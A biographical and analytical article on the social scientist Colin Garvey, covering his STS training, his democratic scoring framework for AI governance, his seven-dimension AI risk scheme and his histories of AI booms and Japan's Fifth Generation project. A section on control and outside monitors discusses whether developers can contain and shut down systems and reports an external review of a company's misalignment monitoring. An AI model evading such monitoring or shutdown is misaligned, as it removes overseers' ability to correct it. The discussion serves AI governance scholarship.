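# Colin Garvey: from science and technology studies at Rensselaer to Stanford and Japan

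## Japan, the Japanese language and the Rensselaer department that trained him

Colin Garvey is an American social scientist and Zen priest who studies the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and how societies govern its risks. He earned his PhD in 2019 at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an engineering university in Troy, New York, then held a joint fellowship at two Stanford institutes, and moved back to Japan in 2020. His publications appear under Colin Garvey, Colin K. Garvey and, in 2021, Shunryu C. Garvey. Garvey's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) is headed Shunryu Colin Garvey.

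### From Vassar to Sanjo and back

Garvey, who comes from Indiana, finished a bachelor's degree in Japanese literature and language and in media studies at Vassar College, in New York State, in 2008. That year he moved to Sanjo, a city in Niigata Prefecture, to teach in elementary and junior high schools as an assistant language teacher. The fullest account of his time there is Honoka Uchida's profile in The Mainichi, *American Buddhist priest, sociologist working for regional revitalization in Japan* (2021). Two years into the job, he was wondering why he lived so far from his family and friends, and he went to a session of zazen, seated Zen meditation, led by Doushun Sato at a local Soto temple. Sato told him that meditation was training and not a religious act. This suited Garvey, who had wanted to be a scientist as a child and had kept his distance from religion. He began meditating before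 work, and at 27 he became Sato's disciple. Sources differ on when he became a monk or priest. *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), a profile and interview from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, describes him as a monk during his teaching years, while The Mainichi dates his priesthood to after his return to Japan in autumn 2020.

In 2012 Garvey passed N1, the highest of the five levels of the Japanese Language Proficiency Test. The test covers vocabulary, grammar, reading and listening but not speaking or writing, so it supports only part of the description on his CV ("Fluent Speaker, Excellent Reader, Skilled Writer"). His paid translation work is better evidence of the Japanese a researcher needs. Between 2014 and 2018, while a graduate student, he translated more than 75 scientific articles and abstracts.

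Sources disagree about when Garvey entered Rensselaer. Stanford HAI says he returned to the United States in 2014 and then began his PhD, while The Mainichi says he returned in 2012. The evidence for 2012 is much stronger. His CV lists a National Science Foundation fellowship from 2012 to 2014, under a programme that paid graduate students to work with schools, and a travel grant to a conference in Montpellier in 2013. By June 2014 he had published a commentary that gave Rensselaer's department as his address, and he received a master's degree in 2015. The Mainichi also says his doctorate took seven years, and he completed it in 2019. Even the Stanford profile fits 2012, since it says he taught for four years after a degree that he finished in 2008. Perhaps the profile's 2014 date was mistakenly taken from the next event it describes, Stephen Hawking's public warning about AI that year.

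Whether he arrived in 2012 or 2014 affects the account of why he went to graduate school. If he arrived in 2014, AI was his subject almost from the start, but if he arrived in 2012, he had been a student for about two years before Hawking's warning. His CV lists early travel grants for meetings on the history and philosophy of biology, and his first conference papers on AI date from autumn 2015. It seems he came to Rensselaer for science and technology studies and took up AI there.

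### A department concerned with who decides

The field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society shapes science and technology and how they shape society. Historians, sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists all work in it. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) did much to start the field by encouraging scholars to treat scientific facts as products of investigations shaped by social conditions. Some STS scholars study scientists at work, as Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar did in their ethnography of a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute. Others, including Garvey in most of his work, study the effects of technologies and who controls them.

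Rensselaer founded its department in 1982, according to the call for applicants in Georgia Tech's *PhD Program in Science and Technology Studies* (2019). It launched the doctorate in 1988, and the programme was among the first in the world, according to STS Infrastructures, an online resource. According to the 2019 call, the department no longer admitted students for a master's alone, but doctoral students could earn one along the way, which explains the master's degree Garvey received midway through his doctorate. On its website, Rensselaer describes the department's research as "problem-centered", meaning that students start from a practical problem and use whatever theories and methods help with it, including ethnographic fieldwork.

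Langdon Winner, a political theorist who holds a chair in the department, is known for arguing that technologies embody political choices. The Society Pages, a sociology website, places his books in a tradition that goes back to Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, two earlier critics of industrial society. The best-known example in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) is a set of overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building, had them built too low for buses to pass beneath. Winner argued that this kept poorer and Black residents, who depended on buses, away from a public beach. On this view, a bridge can restrict people as a law does, but without a vote and long after its builder has gone. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the parkways' rules already barred buses and trucks, so the height of the bridges made little difference. This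 objection weakens the example more than Winner's general claim. Winner also held that some technologies require a particular political order whatever their designers intend, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

Engineering students at Rensselaer also met these ideas. *Integrating Technical, Social, and Aesthetic Analysis in the Product Design Studio*, a paper on the university's design programme, takes up Winner's proposal for a field of "political ergonomics". Winner wanted designers to consider how a technology fits the political life of the people who live with it, just as ordinary ergonomics considers how a tool fits the body.

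Much of STS opposes technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed course to which society can only adapt, because if technologies embody choices, someone could have chosen otherwise. Winner had examined the related fear that technology had escaped human control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), and in 2017 Garvey organised three linked conference sessions on "Making Sense of Autonomous Technologies, 40 Years Later", a title that seems to refer to that book. In his interview with Stanford HAI, Garvey made a practical case against determinism: "If it seems inevitable, what else is there to say except 'I'd better adapt'?" People who accept that AI is coming in only one form will discuss how to live with its effects rather than which effects they want. Garvey also said that people use talk of inevitability politically, to the advantage of those who gain from AI.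 His example was the argument that a supposed arms race with China leaves America no choice. Such talk plausibly has this effect, but it is harder to show that anyone intends it, since a person may call a technology inevitable simply because he believes it is.

Winner's argument leaves open how a society should choose, and on this question Garvey's training draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, began with an official who must make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official first lists every value at stake in order of importance (full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings, the prevention of a stock market crash), then rates every possible outcome by how much of these values it secures, and then picks the policy that scores best. Lindblom held that this can work only for very simple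 problems. For anything complicated, there are too many values and outcomes to compare, and people disagree about the ranking. Often they cannot say how they would rank two values in general, and find out only when they must choose between two actual policies. *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary from the University of Utah, lists as the first difference between the textbook method and practice that officials choose goals and analyse policies as one activity.

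Officials compare a few options that differ only a little from present policy, try one, watch what happens and adjust, and Lindblom thought they should. He called this "successive limited comparisons", or muddling through. Its main advantage is that mistakes stay small enough to correct. But each comparison leaves a great deal out, and Lindblom's answer was to rely on other people. A short text that looks to be his own, in Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action*, describes two ways of coordinating a complex undertaking. One is central control, where information goes to the center and instructions come back. The other is mutual adjustment, where independent parties deal directly with one another without a center. Each party still overlooks things, but another may care a good deal about them and will protest, so the bargaining as a whole can take account of more than any single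 analyst could.

Applying incrementalism to technology raises two difficulties. Critics, among them the policy scholar Yehezkel Dror in the 1960s, argued that small steps make sense only where present policy is tolerable and past experience still applies, which is doubtful for a new technology. The method also relies on insiders' knowledge. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a briefing for transport planners in the west of England, explains that officials know the steps that led to the present policy and outsiders do not, so each can talk sensibly and still baffle the other. Anyone who wants the public to take part in decisions about AI has to deal with that gap in knowledge.

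Edward Woodhouse, Garvey's adviser, applied Lindblom's approach to dangerous technologies. He also co-wrote the 1993 edition of the textbook *The Policy-Making Process* with Lindblom. Garvey told Stanford HAI that mid-twentieth-century social scientists doubted humanity could control its technologies, especially nuclear weapons. By the late 1980s the disasters they feared had mostly not happened, and Woodhouse asked why. The strategies he found in the successful cases make up Intelligent Trial and Error, the framework Garvey later used in his dissertation on AI.

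Winner's part in Garvey's training is less certain. He and Woodhouse are two of the four referees on Garvey's CV, which shows that Winner knew the work well enough to vouch for it, but there is no stronger evidence connecting him to the thesis. Garvey's debt to Lindblom's tradition is clearer. In the first line of his CV, Garvey describes his subject as "decision making under the conditions of complexity, uncertainty, and disagreement", which are roughly the conditions in which Lindblom thought the textbook method fails.

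Garvey's complaint about technocratic decision making comes from this tradition. The term means leaving choices about a technology to technical experts and executives, without the other people it affects. In his thesis, *Averting A.I. Catastrophe*, Garvey (2019) traced the risks of AI to this way of deciding. He applied the same reasoning to privacy in remarks to Stanford HAI. When a company trains a model on people's data without their consent, he preferred to say that it made the decision with nobody present to defend the public's right to privacy. In Lindblom's terms, the party that would have protested was missing. This diagnosis suggests a remedy, whereas calling the decision an ethical lapse does not tell anyone how to prevent the next one. But it assumes that a representative who took part would also have the power to change the outcome.

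### Student work outside AI, and the uses of Japanese

His first journal publication was about evolution, not computers. Caporael and Garvey (2014), in *The primacy of scaffolding within groups for the evolution of group-level traits*, replied to an article by Paul Smaldino on traits that belong to a group as a whole and not to any single member, such as a division of labour. Garvey and Linnda Caporael, a Rensselaer professor, welcomed the concept but thought that it used the word "group" for two different things, since a pair of people meet in person while a population of thousands is held together by shared symbols. Caporael and Garvey proposed to start with how face-to-face groups evolved and how people develop within them, and to build the theory of larger cultural traits from there.

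With Ron Eglash, who studies mathematics and technology across cultures, Garvey wrote two book chapters on generative justice, Eglash's term for arrangements in which the value that people and natural systems produce returns to them instead of going to a company or a state. "Basins of Attraction for Generative Justice" (2014) appeared in a volume on chaos theory in politics. In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system settles into the same final pattern. The 2015 chapter uses the Japanese example of *satoyama*, the belt of managed woodland, fields and ponds between a village and the mountains, where farming and wildlife have long depended on each other.

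Garvey and Daniel Chard wrote a later chapter, "Disrupting the AAA$" (2018), for a documentary history of Science for the People, a movement of radical American scientists that began during the Vietnam War. The dollar sign is a jibe at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), whose meetings the activists disrupted. Garvey was working mainly on AI by then, so the chapter was a side project, but it was a fitting one for a student of Winner's and Woodhouse's department because the scientists in the book were arguing with their own profession over whom research should serve.

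In 2015 and 2016, Garvey co-taught Rensselaer's introductory course on science, technology and society, which drew more than a hundred students. He also helped found a group for early-career members of the Society for the History of Technology.

Japanese mattered to Garvey's research in several ways, most directly by giving him access. *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance* (Garvey, 2017), a summary of his thesis project, lists among its sources participant observation "at AI conferences and laboratories in the USA and Japan". Participant observation means joining in the life of a place while taking notes on it, and an observer who cannot follow the talk between colleagues misses most of what he came to learn. It is hard to judge how much of the Japanese fieldwork reached the finished thesis, because its abstract mentions conferences and interviews but not laboratories or Japan.

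Knowing Japanese also helped Garvey compare Japan with the United States. In October 2015, in Albuquerque, he gave one of his earliest papers on AI, about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government computing programme of the 1980s. The next year, in Singapore, he compared how the United States and Japan governed the risks of AI. He could read what Japanese engineers and officials had written for one another, whereas historians of such a subject who read only English depend on what Americans wrote about Japan at the time, often as worried competitors.

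## The doctoral work: scoring how democratically AI is governed

Garvey turned to AI after the physicist Stephen Hawking began warning the public about it in 2014. Stanford HAI connects Garvey's research on the risks of AI with an editorial that Hawking co-wrote in The Guardian, but it seems to have the wrong newspaper. The article that fits its description is *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent on 1 May 2014, whose full headline is about whether people take AI seriously enough (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Hawking and his co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

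Garvey took up the subject, but in the summary of his thesis project that he presented in February 2018, he complained that warnings from Hawking and those who followed him had fixed the public conversation on human extinction and crowded out more careful views. The Independent article is broader than this complaint suggests. It begins with autonomous weapons, goes on to economic upheaval, and only then reaches machines that nobody can control. Still, Garvey may be right about what the public took from it.

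In 2016 Garvey reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for ICON, a journal on the history of technology. Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its goals in ways its makers could not stop. Garvey's thesis summary cites Bostrom among "dystopians" who see only existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future. He contrasted them with utopians who see no risk, and thought both views left the public with nothing to decide: "either nothing needs to be done, or nothing can be done." This is a harsh reading of Bostrom, whose book has the word "strategies" in its subtitle. Garvey wanted a position between the two, and by December 2016 he was giving talks that applied his adviser's framework, Intelligent Trial and Error (ITE), to AI.

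### Why the feared disasters did not come

ITE grew out of the question of why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had both worked for Charles Lindblom at Yale and written dissertations on regulation, took up this question in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988). Perhaps Americans had been lucky, or perhaps the harm had not yet appeared, since some cancers take decades to develop. Regulators might also have improvised against each danger without learning anything useful for the next. Morone and Woodhouse explored a fourth possibility, that people had gradually worked out a system for preventing disasters. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (splicing genetic material from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect. They initially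 believed that the government had handled these risks badly, but changed their minds.

Early pesticide use is an example of ordinary trial and error. In the 1870s beekeepers noticed that the new insecticides were harming their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found many of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to spray only after the blossom was over, and growers quickly complied. This worked because the damage was easy to see and small enough to put right. Morone and Woodhouse recognised that with many modern hazards, a mistake may affect millions of people, may be irreversible, and may take years to notice. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

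So they looked for what regulators had added to trial and error, and found four strategies. Regulators built in protections to limit the damage from accidents, and sometimes assumed the worst when uncertain. They tested before use instead of waiting for victims. They also set priorities, because nobody could examine all of the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use. With learning from experience, these made up the original five strategies.

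Genetic engineering came closest to the complete system. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and start epidemics. Scientists adopted rules and safeguards, then ran thousands of experiments without any known harm to health. *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, says this controversy faded because scientists came to agree on the risks of gene splicing and how to limit them, while the one over nuclear power continued because they had reached no such agreement about reactors. Yet reactors also had a good safety record. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design, but people living within fifty miles received, on average, less than 1 percent of a year's natural background radiation.

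The nuclear case complicates any lesson about democracy drawn from this history. Morone and Woodhouse noted that the Atomic Energy Commission had been at the centre of nuclear policy, and that many people considered its decision making badly flawed because outsiders had too little chance to examine it. Yet reactors ran for over two decades without significant harm to public health. The study also covers only unintended physical harm from civilian technologies in one country. It leaves out unemployment, weapons, and the 1984 pesticide plant leak that killed several thousand people in the Indian city of Bhopal. Garvey went beyond the evidence behind the framework when he told Stanford HAI that the world had avoided nuclear war as well as a synthetic plague.

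### Twenty questions and a grade

Garvey's immediate reason for applying ITE to AI was how technology companies were using the word "democratize". Microsoft, Google, IBM and others had announced that they would democratize AI, and were putting programming tools and code libraries online for free. Garvey (2018), in *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, found it unclear how this differed from earlier freeware. He wanted to give the word a political meaning, which he later described to Stanford HAI as "something more like popular control". Free tools don't provide that control, because a company that gives them away can still decide alone what to build next.

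He defended popular control as a right, but he also thought that democratic decisions turn out more intelligent than the alternatives, and mentioned the wisdom of crowds. This second claim is important to his argument, but the usual demonstrations of crowd wisdom average the guesses of people who have not consulted one another, whereas people who deliberate can talk one another into a mistake.

The version of ITE in the 2018 paper has five strategies with four questions each. An assessor scores a technology from 1 to 5 on every question and reads the total as a percentage, since the maximum is 100. The questions in the table paraphrase Garvey's, and the scores are invented for an imaginary AI developer to show how the arithmetic works.

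| Strategy | Questions | Invented score (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Public deliberation | 1. Did deliberation start early in development? 2. Do people debate the widest feasible range of concerns? 3. How well informed are they? 4. Is the debate deep and recurring, or short and superficial? | 10 |
| Democratic decision making | 5. Do all significant stakeholders have representatives? 6. Is the process highly transparent? 7. Do advocates or critics carry the burden of proof? 8. Do several parties share the authority to decide? | 5 |
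| Prudence | 9. Are there strict precautions from the start, such as containment? 10. Are there extra precautions for worst cases and unknown dangers? 11. Does use grow gradually, or do makers rush to market? 12. How easily can they recall, change or end the technology? | 6 |
| Preparation for learning from experience | 13. How strict is testing before release? 14. Do parties with different interests monitor development and use, extensively and with enough money? 15. What capacity is there to correct errors? 16. How strong are the incentives to correct them? | 9 |
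| Appropriate expertise | 17. What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? 18. Does any research address how organisations could learn better? 19. How much expert advice do groups without resources get? 20. How many skilled communicators can reach the wider public? | 7 |
| Total | | 37 |

The imaginary developer's grade of 37% for democratic governance is only about 21% of the way from the lowest possible grade to the highest. No question can be scored below 1, so grades run from 20% to 100%, and the developer is 17 points above the minimum out of a possible 80. Its 5 for decision making can only mean three scores of 1 and one of 2. A developer with the middle score of 3 on every question would get 60%, though it would be exactly halfway up the range.

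All questions also carry equal weight, so an extra point for skilled communicators makes up for a point lost on containment. A technology with top marks on sixteen questions and the lowest mark on all four under prudence would get 84%, although its makers had taken hardly any precautions. The paper has no rule for telling a 2 from a 3, so two careful assessors could produce quite different grades. The separate answers are more useful than the sum because each one points to something a developer or a government could change.

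Only prudence and preparation for learning clearly come from the 1988 study. Setting priorities is no longer a strategy, and deliberation, democratic decision making and appropriate expertise have been added. Garvey describes ITE as combining the philosophy of technology with the political theory that Woodhouse later developed with Lindblom. There may be excellent reasons for the change, but 60 of the 100 points are now for things that Morone and Woodhouse did not set out to test, since they deliberately left interest-group politics out of their study.

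### Four barriers, and no published grade

The 2018 paper contains no scores for AI. Garvey reports only "preliminary evaluations", which pointed to four barriers:

- People talk about AI as if its course were fixed, which reduces debate to being for it or against it.
- In the armed forces and in industry, technical experts and executives decide from the top down and out of public view.
- Research moves so fast that developers have little incentive to take strict precautions at the start, and organisations have no time to respond to unintended effects.
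- The industry was setting up its own bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, and it was doubtful whether companies could police their own conflicts of interest.

It is not clear from the abstract whether the thesis gives AI a full set of scores. Garvey says there that he uses the twenty points to evaluate barriers and propose strategies, but he doesn't mention a grade. He may not have needed one, because his argument depends on the four barriers, and someone could accept all of them without believing that a percentage can measure democracy.

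Of these barriers, Garvey returned most often to the belief that AI's course is fixed. He objected to talk of inevitability partly because it treats AI as a single thing that is all good or all bad. He told Stanford HAI that his remedy was to divide the risks by domain and ask who benefits and who is in danger in each, so that people can see specific places where someone could decide differently.

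Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) reached a similar view in *The Stories We Govern By*, which compares three texts. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI already does. They concluded that all three camps treat the path of AI as settled and so narrow the choices that governments consider. This partly contradicts their own report that MIRI wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate development and that DAIR thinks communities can reshape or refuse AI. Neither position makes much sense if the path is settled. The criticism fits Andreessen better, along with the companies and officials who tell the public to adapt. Garvey's picture of the dystopian who thinks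 nothing can be done has the same weakness, since the people most afraid of extinction often ask for the most drastic intervention.

### The thesis and its seven kinds of risk

Garvey completed *Averting A.I. Catastrophe* in August 2019. He wanted to know what the risks of AI are, who creates them, whom they endanger, and how people can reduce them. He was unwilling to let technical experts set the categories because he thought he would inherit their hype and their habit of looking for the source of a risk in the technology and never in the society around it. He observed AI conferences, held semi-structured interviews with experts, and analysed texts about AI. These methods are much better suited to studying who makes decisions and how they talk about danger than to estimating how likely a danger is.

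Garvey sorted what he found into an "AI risk horizon" with seven dimensions: military, political, economic, social, environmental, psycho-physiological and existential. He had described the first four in the 2018 summary. The military risk was a new generation of autonomous weapons, which he considered serious even without *Terminator* scenarios. His example of political risk was the 2016 American election, in which, he wrote, news feeds sorted voters into echo chambers and campaigns aimed messages at the people who were easiest to manipulate.

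On economic risk, he compared two estimates of the share of jobs that machines might take over. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated 47% in the United States, while Melanie Arntz and colleagues later estimated 9% across the richer countries of the OECD. He concluded only that experts did not know. The social risk was discrimination, because AI systems learn biases from data that people have produced and repeat them, for instance in criminal sentencing.

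The seventh dimension changed from "spiritual" in 2018 to existential risk in the thesis, although Garvey had presented the 2018 scheme as a way to break the "singular focus on existential risk". He still raised the spiritual concern in 2020, when he spoke to Stanford HAI of "a profound kind of spiritual suffering". He cited as signs of it the deaths of despair in the United States and the rise of depression and suicide among teenagers, including those in the middle class.

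The boldest claim in the thesis is that the risks in all seven dimensions come from technocratic decision making. Garvey argued that a small elite stands to gain enormously from AI while most people bear the danger, writing that "one person's risk is another's profit". This explains a great deal about why companies release harmful systems, but it is less convincing as an explanation of every risk. Biased data would exist under any form of government, and a majority could vote for a system that harms a minority. Two democracies could also drive each other into an arms race with full public support. It is more defensible to claim that technocratic decision making lets through risks that other people would have tried to stop.

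### Control, speed and outside monitors

Hawking and colleagues had written that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all. This distinction is a problem for Garvey's argument because ITE deals mainly with who controls AI. A developer could consult everyone, publish its reasoning and share its authority, and still build a system it had no technical means of controlling.

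Garvey's framework allows a reply. If advocates carry the burden of proof, the developer must show that it can contain the system and shut it down before development continues. If several parties share authority, some of them will have nothing to gain from going ahead and can refuse. Both would make a reckless decision less likely. But somebody still has to find out whether the system is controllable, and that is technical work. Garvey called purely technical approaches to safety insufficient. He may be right, but they could still be indispensable. Learning from experience is also little help if the first serious error leaves no chance to correct it, as Morone and Woodhouse understood when they put protection and advance testing ahead of it. If this objection holds, the prudence questions should be conditions that a developer must meet, which a simple sum of scores cannot enforce.

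Another worry is that broad deliberation takes months or years, and by then developers may have replaced the system that people were discussing. Garvey partly conceded this when he wrote that some hierarchy is inevitable because decisions without it can take so long. But he also argued that people choose the speed of development. Question 11 rewards gradual growth, and he told Stanford HAI that he wanted policy to slow innovation so that social institutions could cope. He also thought that people had debated AI widely in earlier decades but forgot the debate whenever the field collapsed. On this view, deliberation seems slow partly because each generation starts it again. Concern about nuclear technology, he thought, continued and influenced that industry.

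Garvey lacked a way to slow everyone at once. A company or country that waits may lose its place to a rival. He responded that a long AI arms race between America and China would have no winners, which gives both sides a reason to stop but no way to trust each other.

Standing monitors would help with speed, because they can follow a technology while the public debate catches up. Question 14 is about such monitors, and events of 2026 can illustrate how an assessor might answer it now, though the judgement here is not Garvey's. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). In October the evaluation group METR published an outside review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. METR's best guess was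 that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assessor might give this a 3. Outsiders do examine developers, and some publish unwelcome findings. But the Illinois audits have not begun, and the public sees less than the reviewers do. Garvey wanted "multi-partisan" monitoring, which would also require monitors who answer to the people at risk, such as workers whose jobs are in danger.

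## His histories of AI: promises, threats and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Garvey's historical work supports his objection to treating AI's course as fixed, because a historian can point to moments when someone could have decided differently. In a 2017 call for papers for a session at the Society for the History of Technology, he complained that people inside AI had written most of its history, usually as a story of progress with a few setbacks. He thought this version helped close down democratic debate about what should come next.

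The paper he gave at that meeting, in Philadelphia, became his best-known essay on AI's past. The judges awarded a prize to his whole panel rather than to his paper alone, although Stanford HAI's profile page, *Shunryu Colin Garvey*, calls it "Best Early Career Paper" and his CV has "Panel/Paper". The Society for the History of Technology's rules, *Competition for Best Graduate or Early-Career Panel at the SHOT Annual Meeting* (2017), offered $1000 to the best panel, for its early-career members to share. *Youjung Shin has received the Award of the Best Early Career Scholar* (2018), a notice from a fellow panellist's South Korean university, KAIST, also describes an award to the panel. The society's online magazine published three of the panel's papers in March 2018.

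### How predictions became funding

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, divides the history of AI into three booms, or periods of high hopes and generous funding, a scheme he took from the Japanese AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo. An AI winter is the slump that follows a boom, when the field loses its credibility and funding. Garvey covers the first two booms, from 1956 to 1996, and explains them by what researchers said AI would one day do. He borrows from linguistics the idea that making a promise is an action, because it commits the speaker. Other people can then rely on that commitment to spend money before anything exists.

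He begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field. In a talk published in 1958, they told the Operations Research Society of America, a group with close ties to the military, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music. They added that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert the world to something only a decade away.

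The US Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite. Garvey argues that the predictions caught ARPA's attention and led it to fund Simon, Newell and their colleagues at unprecedented levels. He may make the connection too direct, since ARPA did not open the office that paid for most AI research until 1962, and the office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, already had his own ambitions for computing. The predictions probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from Sputnik's.

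They also alarmed people about jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed more than 800 publications on automation and related changes from 1956 to 1963, and President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject in 1964. The fear faded later in the decade, when the promised machines had not arrived. In the early 1970s ARPA cut its funding, and some researchers saw contracts worth two million dollars a year shrink to almost nothing. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that researchers had delivered much less than they promised, but felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last, "so they promised more".

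The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this winter happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he argues that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. According to his lecture slides, membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. He accepts that money became tighter at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, according to a summary of an interview with him by the podcast network TWiT. Garvey's main witnesses to the cuts, Moravec and Edward Feigenbaum, both worked at Stanford in the 1970s. Garvey seems to have generalised from a few elite laboratories to the whole field, and he relied on insiders, whose histories he had set out to correct.

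The second winter was limited too. Shin's paper in *Technology's Stories*, v. 6, no. 1 (2018), describes the late 1980s and early 1990s as a prosperous time for South Korean AI researchers. But Haigh agrees with Garvey about the American boom that preceded this winter. In a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh describes a government-funded bubble in the 1980s that burst, leading to a two-decade slump.

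### Feigenbaum's warning about Japan

Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, led the revival. His technical idea was the expert system, a program that stores the rules of a specialist, such as a chemist or a doctor, and applies them to new cases. In Garvey's account, he also had a plan for restoring the funding. American officials no longer trusted promises about AI, but they were worried about Japan, whose cars and electronics were selling very well. Feigenbaum learned that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was planning a national AI project based loosely on his expert systems.

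MITI announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) at a conference in Tokyo in 1981 and launched it in 1982. Nilsson (2013), in *The Japanese Create a Stir*, gives its goal as computers that could draw inferences from large stores of knowledge and communicate in ordinary human language. In a keynote speech in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured computer science departments at his own expense, warning about the project.

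In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important to a nation's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to build a knowledge industry. They concluded that Japan was using the project to try to become the world's dominant industrial power, and that America needed a large project of its own for national defence.

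Garvey argues that the supposed threat did the work that promises no longer could. These are his figures for the Japanese project and the programmes that governments and companies justified by it:

| Programme | Who paid or took part | Garvey's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (FGCS) | Japanese government | $500 million over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | 13 American corporations | none given |
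| Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) | DARPA | $1 billion over ten years |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |
| Alvey | United Kingdom | $500 million |

Even without MCC, the responses add up to $3 billion, or six times Garvey's figure for the project that provoked them.

Feigenbaum later claimed in an oral history that his book had "a huge influence" on Strategic Computing and had won over congressional staff. The main history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002) by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, supports part of this claim. According to *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern Branwen's review of that history, the programme's backers used fear of the Japanese project to lobby Congress for technologies they already wanted to develop, including new chips, parallel computers and self-driving vehicles. The 1983 book came too late to have prompted two other projects. American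 companies founded MCC in 1982, and a British committee recommended what became the Alvey programme that same year. Those were responses to Japan's announcement, or at most to Feigenbaum's lectures.

Garvey writes that a threat is as good as a promise because both commit the speaker to a course of action. This does not quite describe Feigenbaum, who was warning Americans about what someone else would do and committed himself to nothing. But the difference helps Garvey's argument, because a researcher who breaks a promise loses credibility, whereas if a warning proves false, people can say that the foreigner failed. In a 1983 review of the book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out how little the claims had changed, since Simon and Newell had said 25 years earlier that they were close to what Japan now hoped to achieve.

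Feigenbaum may not have been as calculating as Garvey suggests. A man who sincerely expected the Japanese to succeed might have both praised the project in Tokyo and warned about it at home, even though doing so looks two-faced.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI and a colleague of Feigenbaum's at Stanford, saw the same exaggeration but did not attribute it to a plan. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the magazine Reason, he observed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on "their colleagues and their governments". Some wrote as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He attributed the excitement partly to journalists, whose interest in AI seemed to return every seven years. He thought there was more behind the excitement this time, because companies would pay for what expert systems could do.

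McCarthy called Feigenbaum and McCorduck "properly cautious" about the form an American project should take. He was more worried about an Apollo-style remedy, which would follow a precise plan and cut whatever fell outside it. He thought this would be disastrous for AI because nobody could predict which research would matter. His example was the integrated circuit, whose modern form came from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. He wanted funders to choose among researchers' own proposals, and he welcomed MCC as a new source of money for basic research.

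### Why people remember the Fifth Generation as a failure

Garvey wrote about Japan's FGCS project in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (Pacific Historical Review, 2019). He describes it as the first large national AI project free from military influence and corporate profit motives, and as open, international and aimed at public goods. It planned no commercial products. He asks why people nevertheless came to remember it as a failure.

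His answer seems to be that the project came during a shift between two ways of organising research. The state paid for science under the older American system, but research is increasingly a private business under the newer one, which he calls neoliberal. By the time the FGCS ended, a public project without products had little to show by the new standard. In the 2018 essay he also blamed the collapse of Japan's economy in the early 1990s, and Americans who rewrote history to say they had never taken the threat seriously. McCarthy, however, had already doubted in 1983 that the project would reach its larger goals in ten years, though he expected it to build its parallel machines. On a visit he had asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and learned that nobody was.

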